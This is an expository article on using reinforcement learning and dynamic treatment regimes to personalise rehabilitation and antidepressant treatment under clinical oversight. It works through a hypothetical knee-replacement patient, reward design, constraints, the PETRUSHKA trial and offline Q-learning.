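# Personalising treatment and rehabilitation plans with machine learning, within safe limits and under clinical oversight

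## Treatment as a series of decisions

Personalised treatment planning means fitting treatment to the individual patient rather than to the average patient with the same diagnosis. Clinicians have always done this by judgement. Researchers now also try to do it with machine learning, in which software learns from data what to recommend instead of following instructions that somebody wrote out in full. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies from 2014 to 2024, concentrated in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health.

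Much of this care involves repeated decisions. A doctor who prescribes a blood thinner checks how the blood clots, changes the dose and checks again. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, which grew out of work on that kind of drug, describes the general cycle, in which the patient comes in at regular intervals, someone takes measurements, and the next treatment depends on those measurements and everything that came before. Rehabilitation follows the same cycle, but the benefit of a week's exercise may only show up much later.

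The number of possible treatment plans grows very fast with each added decision. *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation* (Liew, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gives a very simple case in which, each week for 26 weeks, a patient either gets one particular treatment or does not. That gives 2^26, or about 67 million, different plans, and no trial could compare them all. Researchers can look for a good rule instead of the best plan, and use it to decide each week what to do next based on the patient's condition.

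### A knee patient, and the vocabulary

An invented patient, a woman of 68, had her knee replaced two weeks ago. Every Monday she gets one of five daily exercise levels for the coming week: 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 minutes. She scores her pain from 0 to 10, and a physiotherapist scores her knee function from 0 to 100, where 100 means no limitation. The exercise levels are realistic. According to the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons' *Total Knee Replacement Exercise Guide*, surgeons and physiotherapists may recommend 20 to 30 minutes of exercise daily in early recovery, or even two or three such sessions a day, plus walking.

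Her situation is usually described in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that seeks the rule with the highest total reward over a series of decisions. Her *state* is what is known about her when a decision is due: pain, function score, current exercise level and perhaps the days since surgery. The *action* is the level chosen for the week. The *reward* is a number that represents the treatment goal and that the software is designed to maximise. For her, it could be the week's gain in function score minus twice any rise in pain, though this formula is crude and choosing a good one is a separate problem. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state she may be in. If the state consists of eleven pain scores, ten bands of function and five current levels, the policy is a table with 550 entries, each holding a number of minutes. Getting those entries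 right is a far smaller task than comparing the 244 million ways of filling twelve weeks with five levels.

Statisticians arrived at nearly the same idea separately and call it a *dynamic treatment regime*. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, define it as a sequence of decision rules, one for each decision point, where each rule takes the patient's measurements and treatments so far and returns one treatment. The treatments a rule may return usually depend on that history too. For example, if patients who start a drug have to stay on it, stopping is not an option for them. The optimal regime is the one that would give the best average result if the whole population followed it, though a particular patient may still do worse under it than under another regime.

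*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy a little more loosely, as a set of probabilities over the actions. In a given state, the policy might assign 30 minutes with probability 0.9 and 40 minutes with probability 0.1. This definition is useful when software has to try out different actions.

### Three things called personalisation

People use the word "personalised" for systems that do very different things.

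The simplest systems choose a treatment once, using what is known at the start. *Development of a Personalized m/eHealth Algorithm for the Resumption of Activities* describes a planned app for knee replacement patients that sorts them into a fast, average or slow recovery track based on their expectations before the operation about returning to work. A system that did only this for the knee patient might put her on the average track and prescribe 20 minutes a day for six weeks, whatever happened during that time.

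Other systems adjust treatment over time by a fixed rule. In *Effects of a 6-Week Hip and Ankle Mobility-Based Rehabilitation Program*, a trial in male student athletes with pain around the kneecap, participants progressed in their hip exercises when their pain was 3 out of 10 or less, they could control hip rotation, and their symptoms had not worsened within 24 hours. A similar rule for the knee patient could raise her exercise level by one if her pain is 3 or less, keep it the same at 4 or 5, and lower it by one at 6 or more. This rule is a dynamic treatment regime because it adjusts her treatment to her condition, but the rule itself stays the same regardless of the outcomes of patients who follow it.

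Many programmes combine a starting choice with fixed rules, which can sound more sophisticated than it is. *Effect of a multi-component enhanced recovery after surgery integrated protocol* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes knee and hip replacement care with "dynamic rehabilitation adjustment", although no part of the programme learned from results. Before surgery, a model with five inputs, including smoking and the joint's range of motion, assigned each patient to a low, moderate or high risk tier. After surgery, the tier and a set of written criteria determined when patients could progress, and doctors consulted step counts from a wristband. In the middle phase of the hip programme, for example, high-risk patients had to meet the criteria on two full days in a row before they could advance.

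The 128 patients who had this care reported less pain and scored better on function than 128 who had the hospital's conventional programme. This is weak evidence for personalisation, because the comparison group was treated in the preceding months and the hospital introduced the whole bundle at once. The anaesthesia also differed, as 98% of the knee patients in the new programme had a general anaesthetic, compared with 86% before. Ma and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups, but adjustment cannot show which part of the bundle led to the better results.

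The systems central to this subject learn a better policy from results. Gazi and colleagues describe phone apps that decide whether to send a health prompt based on information such as the user's heart rate or reported stress. The apps then record how the person responds and use that response to update the policy for later decisions.

In orthopaedics, the closest published parallel to the knee patient is a simulation. *Closed-Loop digital therapeutics empowered by deep reinforcement learning and wearable sensing* (Dong, Chen and Peng, 2026) sets out the full decision problem for recovery after knee ligament reconstruction. The state is a list of 52 numbers from motion sensors, electrodes that pick up muscle activity, and the patient's own reports. The action sets the prescription for the next cycle of about 72 hours. It combines one of four options (add balance training, add strength training,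 keep the regimen, or reduce weight-bearing) with a change in intensity of up to half in either direction and a choice of whether to introduce a harder exercise. The reward combines pain, the share of training completed, and function. The software learned by trial and error on virtual patients, so its results provide some evidence about whether such a system can be built, but very little about how it would affect a real knee.

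Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn its effect. It is useful only if the system learns from results, because a system that chooses once or follows a fixed rule cannot use the information. A system can also stop learning before it is put to use. Gazi and colleagues cite software that trained entirely in a simulator and then, with its policy fixed, beat champion players of a car-racing game. A hospital could likewise buy a policy that was trained on old records and then frozen (regulators would call it locked), and on the ward it would behave like any other fixed rule.

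### Three weeks of decisions

Suppose learning software now sets the knee patient's level. It starts from the fixed rule above but may depart from it. The patient is doing 20 minutes a day when the first week begins.

| Week | Pain and function on Monday | Minutes a day | Pain and function the next Monday | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 40 | 20 | 3 and 45 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| 2 | 3 and 45 | 30 | 4 and 53 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
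| 3 | 4 and 53 | 40 | 5 and 62 | 9 − 2 = 7 |

In the first week her pain is 4, so the rule keeps her at 20 minutes. By the second Monday her pain has dropped to 3, and she goes up to 30. So far the software has done what the fixed rule would have done.

On the third Monday her pain is back at 4, and the fixed rule would keep her at 30 minutes. Suppose the software has data on several hundred people in roughly her state who did 30 minutes, and their average reward was about 6. Only nine did 40 minutes. Their average reward was 5, but with so few people the true average could easily be anywhere from 1 to 9.

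Giving her 30 minutes would be *exploitation*, which means taking the action that looks best on current knowledge, even though that knowledge may be incomplete. Giving her 40 would be *exploration*, which looks slightly worse today but gives the software more information. Pure exploitation can lock in an error. If 40 minutes actually averages 8, software that always picks 30 will make every later patient in her state miss out on two points a week, and because nobody in that state does 40 minutes any more, no new data will correct the error. But with exploration, she bears the risk while later patients get most of the benefit, so software that learns on patients needs limits on what it may try.

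In the table the software explores, and she does 40 minutes.

### Immediate and delayed effects

The experiment with 40 minutes brings a reward of 7 in the third week, the best so far. But on the fourth Monday her knee is swollen and her pain is at 5, and her physiotherapist cuts her to 10 minutes. Over that week function rises by one point and pain falls back to 4, for a reward of 1 and a two-week total of 8. If staying at 30 minutes would have brought 6 and then 5, a total of 11, then 40 minutes was the wrong choice, even though it gave her the best single week.

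Whether software can detect this depends on how its designers framed the problem. A *contextual bandit* treats each decision separately, using the patient's state to choose an action and then receiving a reward. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) places the method midway between plain bandits, which ignore the patient's state, and full reinforcement learning. A contextual bandit doesn't account for the effect of an action on later states, so it would credit the 40 minutes with the 7 points but wouldn't link them to the swollen knee.

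Full reinforcement learning scores an action by everything that follows. Gazi and colleagues write the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and following policy π from then on, as

Q^π(s, a) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H | S₁ = s, A₁ = a],

where E means the average over everything that might happen, R₁ is the reward of the first week, and H, the horizon, is the number of decisions that count. With H = 1 the formula describes a contextual bandit. A common variant has no fixed end and instead multiplies each further week's reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the second week counts γ, the third γ², and so on. The software then looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) decisions, which for γ = 0.9 is ten weeks.

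Over these two weeks alone, 40 minutes is worth 7 + 1γ for the knee patient and 30 minutes is worth 6 + 5γ. The two are equal at γ = 0.25, so her treatment depends on how γ is set. Below 0.25, the software recommends the 40 minutes that made her knee swell, and above 0.25 it recommends 30 minutes.

A bandit is sometimes good enough for medicine, because some problems consist of one decision per patient. In trials that shift the odds of assignment towards the treatment that is doing better, each participant usually gets a single assignment, and Gazi and colleagues note that a bandit is the usual model there. A shorter horizon can also help when data are limited, because rewards summed over many weeks vary a great deal from patient to patient and so take far more patients to estimate. The shorter horizon makes the estimates steadier but biases them towards quick results. A designer with a few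 hundred patients may knowingly accept that bias, or build an early sign of later trouble into the reward.

How much the bias matters depends on the treatment. Frommeyer and colleagues point out that the option with the better immediate reward can be worse in the long run, and that a treatment that shows no benefit at first may be better for the patient once a second one is added. Because rehabilitation involves slow gains and late flare-ups, looking only one week ahead seems likely to mislead often. The knee patient's state held pain, function, level and days since surgery, so even a method with a longer horizon can't respond directly to swelling unless someone enters it.

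### How this differs from a clinician's trial and error

Frommeyer and colleagues observe that doctors also learn part of what they do through trial and error with their own patients, and that even experienced doctors meet conditions they have not seen before. It would be normal for a physiotherapist to move the knee patient up to 40 minutes to see how she coped.

The difference is how many patients one judgement affects. A physiotherapist with a mistaken idea about 40 minutes applies it only to her own patients, and a colleague probably works differently. She also sees things that are hard to encode in a state. Liew and colleagues say clinicians should keep assessing factors such as mood, sleep, fatigue, motivation and support at home themselves, because these fluctuate and are hard to model.

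Software applies the same policy in every clinic. Suppose it serves 5,000 people with new knees, and a tenth of them at some point match the knee patient on her third Monday, with pain at 4, function in the fifties and a current level of 30 minutes. If the table entry for that combination is wrong, all 500 get the wrong exercise time. This can happen without anyone being careless, and in any single clinic it may look like a run of slow recoveries.

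The advantage also comes from the shared policy. One patient supplies only one reward a week, which is very little to learn from, so designers often pool the data and use everyone's results to inform each person's decisions. Pooled data could show that 40 minutes in the third week leads to swelling in the fourth, a pattern that a physiotherapist with a handful of such patients a year might never notice. But Gazi and colleagues warn that pooling can pull the policy towards the average patient, which is bad for anyone who recovers unusually. They also warn that learning software may perform very poorly early on, when there are few data, even if it has mathematical guarantees of long-run performance. The first patients bear the consequences, and every patient who arrives in the same state is exposed to the same mistake until someone corrects the policy.

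## Deciding what to personalise and towards what goal

Designers make some of the mistakes in a shared policy before the software receives any patient data, when they decide which part of the treatment it may vary and what counts as a good result. They also need some reason to think that varying the treatment is worth the effort.

### Whether patients differ enough

Personalisation helps only if the best option differs between patients. If everyone with a knee replacement did better with 40 minutes of exercise than with 30, the same instruction would suit them all, even if some gained one point of function and others gained ten.

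Suppose instead that half of patients gain 4 points more from 40 minutes than from 30, while the other half lose 2. Giving everyone 40 minutes then gains an average of 1 point per patient over giving everyone 30, and sorting every patient correctly would gain 2. Software that sorts 60% of patients correctly gains only 0.8, so the clinic would do better giving everyone 40 minutes. In this example, the software has to sort more than two-thirds of patients correctly to improve on that.

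It is hard to tell whether a treatment works better in some patients than in others, because nobody can observe the same person over the same weeks both with and without it. Someone who seems to respond better than others to an antidepressant might have recovered anyway. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020) note in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* that these apparent differences encourage the assumption that the drugs work better in some people.

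Randomised trials can show indirect signs that a drug's effect varies between patients. If a drug helped some people a great deal and others not at all, scores would usually be more spread out in the drug group than in the placebo group. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, compared the spreads in 169 trials with 58,687 patients and found a ratio very close to 1. *Understanding variability*, an article on this method, counts even a ratio of 1.2 as small.

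This is evidence against large differences between patients, but it isn't conclusive. Write *Y* for a person's improvement on placebo and *D* for the extra improvement the drug brings that person. The variance in the drug group is then

Var(Y + D) = Var(Y) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(Y, D).

If the people who improve least on placebo gain most from the drug, the last term is negative and can hide the variation in *D*. With a standard deviation of 8 for *Y*, 4 for *D* and a correlation of −0.25, the sum is 64 + 16 − 16 = 64, so the ratio is exactly 1 even though the drug's effect varies a lot. According to *Understanding variability*, McCutcheon and colleagues first found that patients on antipsychotics varied less than patients on placebo, but that result depended on assuming that drug and placebo effects rise together. Their data contradicted the assumption, and a later analysis of the same 17,202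 people found that patients on antipsychotics varied more.

There is less evidence in rehabilitation. The protocol for *Subgrouping and TargetEd Exercise pRogrammes for knee and hip OsteoArthritis (STEER OA)*, a pooled analysis of exercise trials, suggests that exercise may have only small to moderate effects because clinicians don't target it at the people most likely to respond, a hypothesis the analysis was designed to test. In stroke, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-based Precision Rehabilitation via Contextual Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, report that about a quarter of participants in two trials of arm therapy kept improving afterwards, while another quarter lost most of their gains. Again, therapy may not have caused all of these differences in outcome.

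### One choice of antidepressant

Patients can also differ in what they want from a treatment. PETRUSHKA, a web tool developed at the University of Oxford, uses these preferences to help a doctor and a patient choose an antidepressant. It makes its recommendation once, at the start of treatment, and does not learn from how that patient responds.

Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, explain how it works. From the primary care records of 187,757 people in England who took fluoxetine, the team built a model that predicts how severe a patient's symptoms would be after eight weeks on that drug. From 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants, they estimated how much better or worse the same patient would do on other drugs. The tool adds the two:

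predicted score on drug X = predicted score on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine.

The fluoxetine prediction is the same for every drug on the list, so only the difference can change how the drugs rank on symptoms. That difference comes from randomised trials, which is sensible because doctors don't prescribe at random, so their records can make one drug look better than another when it isn't.

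The tool also estimates the patient's chance of stopping each drug and the risk of 30 side effects. It combines symptoms, stopping and side effects into one score, with a weight of one third each. The patient says which side effects they most want to avoid, and the tool divides the side-effect third accordingly. The doctor can exclude drugs that don't suit the patient's history or other medicines. Doctor and patient then see the three highest-scoring drugs with their predicted side effects, but they see a drug's name only after picking it. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* reports that the process takes three minutes.

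Cipriani and colleagues published a randomised trial of the tool in JAMA in March 2026. According to HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, they enrolled 540 adults with major depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK, and assigned half to the tool and half to usual care. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports 520 participants, but both articles say the main analysis covered 493.

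| Outcome | With PETRUSHKA | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the drug by 8 weeks, for any reason | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
| Stopped by 8 weeks because of side effects | 22 (9%) | 39 (16%) |
| Self-rated depression at 24 weeks (PHQ-9, lower is better) | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Self-rated anxiety at 24 weeks (GAD-7, lower is better) | 4.6 | 5.8 |

The first row shows the trial's main outcome. HCPLive reports an adjusted relative risk of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88), and roughly one fewer person stopped their drug for every ten who used the tool. This is fairly good evidence that the tool keeps people on treatment.

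The evidence that patients felt better when a tool helped choose their antidepressant is weaker. Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports no significant difference in self-rated symptoms between the groups at 8 weeks. Patients in the tool group rated themselves better at 24 weeks, but they knew that the tool had helped choose their drug, and much of the 24-week data was missing. Assessors who did not know which group a patient was in found no significant difference in symptoms at either time.

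It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from personalising. Three drugs (mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine) made up 81% of prescriptions in the tool group, while 52% of the usual-care group got sertraline. Perhaps a clinic could get much of the benefit by changing its default drug for everyone. Or perhaps asking patients what they want to avoid helps in itself. Cipriani told ConsultantLive that separating such explanations would take a much larger trial with a different design, and that his team is planning a double-blind study to find out whether the benefit comes from shared decision-making.

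In primary care, 36 of 226 patients in the tool group stopped their drug, against 66 of 234 under usual care. Psychiatric Times reports no significant difference among patients treated by psychiatrists, but subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves only 33 people, of whom 5 of 15 stopped with the tool and 3 of 18 without it. Those numbers are too small to support any explanation, though the trial team and Gregory Simon, who wrote an accompanying editorial, may be right to suggest that the tool adds less for psychiatrists because of their experience with these drugs.

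Simon also points out that decades of research on brain scans, genes and other biological markers failed to find reproducible predictors of who responds to which antidepressant. Asking patients about side effects costs little and barely delays treatment, so it seems a reasonable place to start even if people turn out to respond to antidepressants in much the same way.

### A roadmap for rehabilitation

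Rehabilitation involves many decisions over months, and patients have different goals, such as using a hand again or no longer falling. Liew and colleagues propose a system in which the clinician and the patient set the goal and the limits of the plan. A predictive model, the patient's *digital twin*, forecasts what would happen under a given plan, and a planning algorithm tests plans on the twin, searching for the one with the highest reward. The model and the algorithm both draw on a database of results from the patient and thousands of earlier patients.

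The 67 million plans mentioned earlier came from only a yes-or-no choice each week. In Ye and colleagues' simulation of arm therapy after a stroke, the software sets the hours of therapy 12 times, once every two weeks, to a whole number from 0 to 20. That makes 21^12 plans, or about 7 quadrillion. Capping the total at 60 hours reduces this to about 13 trillion.

A planner can avoid checking every sequence of doses by working backwards, which is called dynamic programming. For each possible arm score and number of hours left, it finds the best dose for the last two weeks. It then does the same for the two weeks before, using the value of the best continuation, and so on back to the start. Ye and colleagues divide the arm score into 100 bands, and the hours left can take 61 values, so this takes at most 100 × 61 × 12 × 21 evaluations, or about 1.5 million.

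This works only if the planner can predict what a dose will do, and for that it needs the twin. The twin in Ye and colleagues' simulation is quite small. It follows a hidden quantity *m*, which stands for what the arm has relearned, from one two-week period to the next:

m_next = a·m + b·u + c·y + noise.

Here *u* is the hours of therapy and *y* is a score from 0 to 5 for how the patient uses the arm in daily life, which depends on *m*. Each patient has their own values for *a*, the share of learning that lasts, *b*, the gain from each hour of therapy, and *c*, the gain from everyday use of the arm. At intake the software estimates these values from earlier patients with similar characteristics, so the estimates are very uncertain, but each new score narrows them down. If *a* is low, the patient forgets quickly and may need more frequent booster sessions.

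The term "twin" overstates what this model is, since it consists of three numbers and a curve. Liew and colleagues expect the first forecasts for a new patient to be fairly inaccurate. They envisage much richer models that also use data on brain injury, medical history and sensor readings.

With 100 simulated patients, the plans made this way did better than a schedule that spread the hours evenly. But the simulated patients followed the same kind of equation that the software assumed, so it only had to estimate each patient's parameters. The result suggests that the planning method works if the model has the right form. Trials would need to test whether real patients recover like this.

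### The missing data

Liew and colleagues say that the database their system needs does not exist. Hospital records cover many people but often leave out details that matter in rehabilitation. Research datasets include more of those details but typically cover fewer than 100 people, and different studies may measure recovery differently.

Therapists also rarely document treatment precisely enough. An entry such as "45 minutes of physiotherapy" could mean stretching, stair practice or strength work, so software can't learn which of them helped. Liew and colleagues point to a standard scheme for describing treatments by their active ingredients, and to a new centre, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, that is working on common data standards. One existing collaboration has gathered brain scans and behavioural data from over 2,000 people in more than 65 stroke studies. That is a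 large dataset for the field, but small next to the 187,757 records behind PETRUSHKA's fluoxetine model.

Designers can partly make up for scarce data by giving the software fewer options. *Reinforcement learning in large, structured action spaces* (Phelps, 2020) studied spinal cord injury, where physiotherapists have many treatments and few patients. It grouped similar treatments so that a result from one also informed the software's estimates for the others. In simulation, groups based on physiotherapists' knowledge worked better than groups found by an algorithm, though both improved on the simulated physiotherapists' decisions. The knee patient's five exercise levels limit the software's options in a similar way. If it could pick any number of minutes from 10 to 50, each estimate would be based on far fewer patients, even though the plan would look more personal.

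### Turning a goal into a reward

A wish such as "I want to use my arm again" has to become a number before software can plan for it. Ye and colleagues use the arm-use score at six months plus the average score over the whole period. The final score counts in both parts, so it weighs 13 times as much as any of the 11 scores before it. A plan that leaves someone struggling for months can therefore still rate highest if their final score is high enough. Some patients would accept that, but a person who has to return to work next month might not. Liew and colleagues want the patient and clinician to be able to change such weights, rerun the planner and look at the new plan.

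Rewards often go wrong because designers pick what is easy to count. The simulated knee ligament system of Dong and colleagues, for example, includes the share of training completed in its reward. Suppose the knee patient completes all of a 10-minute programme but only 70% of a 40-minute one. Software that maximises the share completed will keep her at 10 minutes, although she would do 28 minutes on the longer programme. Rewarding minutes instead would push her towards 50, whatever the effect on her knee. Both measures help to check whether she is following the plan, but neither measures her recovery.

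Liew and colleagues describe a similar problem with brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a device such as a robotic arm. Most of these interfaces adapt the computer to the user so that it decodes brain signals as accurately as possible. This can improve control in the short term, but the brain then has less need to relearn, which is the purpose when the device is used as therapy. Rehabilitation robots that guide a limb too much can have the same effect, because patients who could move by themselves become passive.

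A test in the clinic may also miss what the patient cares about. Someone may be able to lift a cup for a therapist and still not use that arm at home. Liew and colleagues suggest adding motion sensors and short phone surveys, two to six times a day, to detect such differences. Other gaps are harder to fill. Ostinelli and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses leave out emotional blunting, a side effect that matters to patients, so the PETRUSHKA tool cannot account for a patient's wish to avoid it.

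The formula can also contain an error that nobody notices. The knee patient's reward so far has been the week's gain in function minus twice any rise in pain. If her pain rises from 4 to 6 in the first week and stays there for six weeks, the penalty is 2 × 2 = 4. If it rises to 6 and falls back to 4 three times in that period, the penalty is 12, even though she is in less pain on average. Software that maximises this reward would therefore select a plan that raises her pain once and keeps it high over one that lets it rise and fall, if the gains in function were equal. Penalising the level of pain instead of the rise removes the problem.

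### Two weightings for the knee patient

Suppose the reward for the next six weeks is now the gain in function minus a weight times the average pain. The twin forecasts the results of two plans:

| Plan | Gain in function | Average pain | Reward if pain counts 3 | Reward if pain counts 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes a day throughout | 24 | 3 | 24 − 9 = 15 | 24 − 12 = 12 |
| 40 minutes for two weeks, then 50 | 31 | 5 | 31 − 15 = 16 | 31 − 20 = 11 |

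The software recommends the faster plan with a weight of 3 and staying at 30 minutes with a weight of 4, even though the forecasts are identical. No amount of data on other patients could determine which weight is right for her.

Her physiotherapist can help her choose one. The faster plan offers 7 more points of function for 2 more points of pain, or 3.5 points of function for each point of pain. If she would want at least 4 points of function for each point of pain, she should stay at 30 minutes. She is unlikely to think in points, so the physiotherapist might ask whether she would put up with worse nights for six weeks to manage the stairs sooner.

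Small errors in the forecast matter just as much. If the faster plan actually brings 29 points of function instead of the forecast 31, its reward at a weight of 3 drops to 14 and the slower plan scores higher. When two plans differ by only one point, each forecast should therefore come with a range, so that the patient and physiotherapist can see how close the plans are.

### What the patient and clinician can rule out

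With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one outcome can offset any harm in another. If the forecast gain in function is large enough, the software will recommend a plan that causes severe pain. A *hard constraint* prevents this by setting a limit the software cannot cross, whereas a *soft constraint* only lowers the reward when the limit is crossed.

Liew and colleagues group the reasons for restricting a plan into clinical ones (such as fatigue or another illness), practical ones (such as travel or insurance coverage), and the patient's preferences. The patient and clinician could set a minimum or maximum amount of daily practice as a hard constraint, and express softer preferences through the reward weights.

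For the knee patient, the surgeon might allow no more than 40 minutes until her next check-up, which rules out the faster plan whatever she thinks about pain. Setting such limits safely also takes clinical evidence. If she is travelling in the fourth week and has only 10 minutes a day, that is a hard constraint too, but only for that week. If she dislikes the exercise bike but would use it if it helped a lot, that is a soft constraint, and the software could take two points off any plan that includes the bike. If she would never use it, her preference should be a hard constraint, or the software may recommend a plan that she won't follow.

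A limit on a single period is easy to build in, because the software can leave out the forbidden options. A limit on the total is harder, since hours used now are not available later. Ye and colleagues handle this by including the remaining hours in the state and giving any dose that exceeds them a reward of minus infinity.

PETRUSHKA treats the doctor's exclusions as hard constraints and the patient's wishes about side effects as soft ones, which only affect how the tool divides a fixed third of the score. In the first version, patients can't tell the tool that they would accept a less effective drug to avoid a particular side effect, although they can still turn down what it suggests.

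### How often to decide

A treatment needs time to take effect before its result can guide the next decision. Ostinelli and colleagues cite guidelines that generally recommend six to eight weeks on an antidepressant before changing or stopping it, so software that reconsidered the drug every week would mostly be reacting to chance. Liew and colleagues describe NeuroAIreh@b, a system that can adjust virtual reality tasks during a session because each attempt quickly succeeds or fails. It aims to keep the patient's success rate between 50% and 70%, a range which shows that the tasks are suitably hard but not that the patient is recovering.

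Frequent decisions let the software correct a poor plan sooner. In Ye and colleagues' simulation, a version that planned only at intake did worse than an even spread of hours until it had data from about ten patients. A version that replanned every two weeks did better than the even spread almost from the start. But each extra decision requires another measurement and some of the clinician's time, and the measurements are noisy. If the knee patient's function score can vary by 5 points from day to day, a 5-point gain in a week is weak evidence that 30 minutes suits her.

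Different parts of a plan can therefore run on different schedules. The knee patient's physiotherapist could adjust the difficulty of an exercise on the day, the software could recommend the patient's minutes each week, and patient and physiotherapist could review the goal and its weights every six weeks. Liew and colleagues also want clinicians to be able to change constraints such as the weekly dose at any time, so they can respond to an infection or a swollen knee.

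## Learning a treatment policy from past patients' records

In *offline reinforcement learning*, software learns a first policy from a fixed set of records that list each patient's states, the treatments clinicians chose and the results. It does not choose treatments for anyone while it learns. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this kind and found that 45 had judged their policies only on historical data, two had used a simulator and three had run a trial in patients.

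Learning from past records puts no patients at risk, but the software can't try treatments itself. If physiotherapists almost never prescribed 50 minutes to people with painful knees, the records can't show what 50 minutes would have done for them. Researchers face the same problem of missing data when they assess whether the new policy is better than what the clinicians did.

### Working backwards through two weeks

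The most common way to learn from records is *Q-learning*. Like the planner for stroke therapy, it works backwards from the last decision, but it estimates the value Q of each action from past patients' results instead of a model of the patient. Suppose a clinic has records of many patients like the knee patient, who all began in the same state and did either 30 or 40 minutes a day in each of two weeks. For the second week, the software distinguishes only between pain of 4 or less and pain of 5 or more. Nothing follows the second week, so its values are simply the average rewards:

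| Pain at the start of week 2 | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 1 | 3 |

For the first week, the software adds the value of the best continuation to the immediate reward. Patients who did 30 minutes had an average reward of 6, and 80% of them started the second week with pain of 4 or less. Those who did 40 minutes had an average reward of 7, but only 30% of them had pain of 4 or less afterwards. With no discounting, this gives

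Q(30 minutes) = 6 + 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 12.2

Q(40 minutes) = 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 11.2.

The best policy is therefore to start with 30 minutes, then move to 40 if pain is 4 or less and stay at 30 if it isn't. In general, the software sets Q(s, a) to the average of

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. For longer treatments it goes through the records again and again until the values settle. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead.

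The software can look for the best policy even if no patient in the records followed it from start to finish, because it can combine the first weeks of some patients with the second weeks of others. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) gives this as a reason for using reinforcement learning in medicine, since the method can find a good strategy in records of treatment that was not optimal. But combining patients this way works only if those in the same recorded state are alike. Someone whose pain is 4 after a week at 40 minutes may have a more irritated knee than someone whose pain is 4 after a week at 30 minutes.

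### Why rare treatments look too good

Suppose that 100 of these patients started the second week with pain of 5 or more, and that three of them actually did 50 minutes. These three happened to have a good week and averaged 9, although 50 minutes would average 0 over a large number of such patients. The best value in that row of the table is now 9 instead of 3, so the first week's values become

Q(30 minutes) = 6 + 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 = 13.4

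Q(40 minutes) = 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 9 = 15.4.

Three patients who happened to do well have changed the software's advice for both weeks. It now recommends 40 minutes in the first week because that is more likely to leave the patient in pain, and 50 minutes appears to work well for patients in pain.

Errors of this kind are mostly overestimates, because the software picks the highest estimate, which is often too high. If five exercise levels are all truly worth 5, and each estimate has a standard error of 2, the highest of the five will average about 7.3. Estimates for rare treatments have the largest errors. If weekly rewards have a standard deviation of 6, the average over 400 patients has a standard error of 0.3, while the average over four patients has a standard error of 3. Software that learned while treating patients would prescribe 50 minutes of exercise, see the poor results and lower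 its estimate, but offline software can't make this correction because it learns only from past records.

*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the value of treatments that the software favours much more than clinicians did. In a simple table like this one, the value after the penalty is

Q = y − α (μ / b − 1).

Here y is the value estimated from the records, b is the share of clinicians' decisions that went to this treatment, and μ is the share it would get from a policy that favours treatments with high values (in proportion to e^Q). The designer sets α, the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, solving for the three treatments together gives these values for patients with pain of 5 or more:

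| Minutes | Clinicians' share b | Estimated value y | Policy's share μ | Value after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.77 | 3 | 0.65 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 9 | 0.24 | 2.1 |

The policy would choose 50 minutes about eight times as often as clinicians did, so that treatment loses almost 7 points. The software goes back to 30 minutes for these patients and for the first week.

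The result depends on α. At 0.2, 50 minutes would still have the highest value, at about 4.3. At a very high α, the policy does little more than copy the clinicians. The penalty is also the same whether a good result was real or due to luck. If the true value of 50 minutes were 9, conservative Q-learning would still reject it, and only data from new patients could show the mistake.

A stricter method rules out rare treatments altogether. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses an algorithm that estimates how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment in a given state and excludes those below a threshold. With a 5% threshold, the software could not recommend 50 minutes here, however high its estimated value.

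### Patients with few similar records

*Support* is the range of patients and treatments for which the data hold enough examples. A large dataset can still have little support for some patients. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 records, of which 200 are from people over 85, and physiotherapists prescribed 40 minutes in six of those cases. The software then has only six examples from which to learn about that treatment in people over 85, and fewer once it divides them by pain and function.

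None of the following methods handles these patients well. Plain Q-learning may recommend a treatment on the basis of six lucky results. Conservative Q-learning will tend to recommend whatever clinicians usually gave older patients, so their plans are barely personalised. A neural network may extrapolate from younger patients, which is fine unless age changes the effect of exercise, in which case it can harm older patients.

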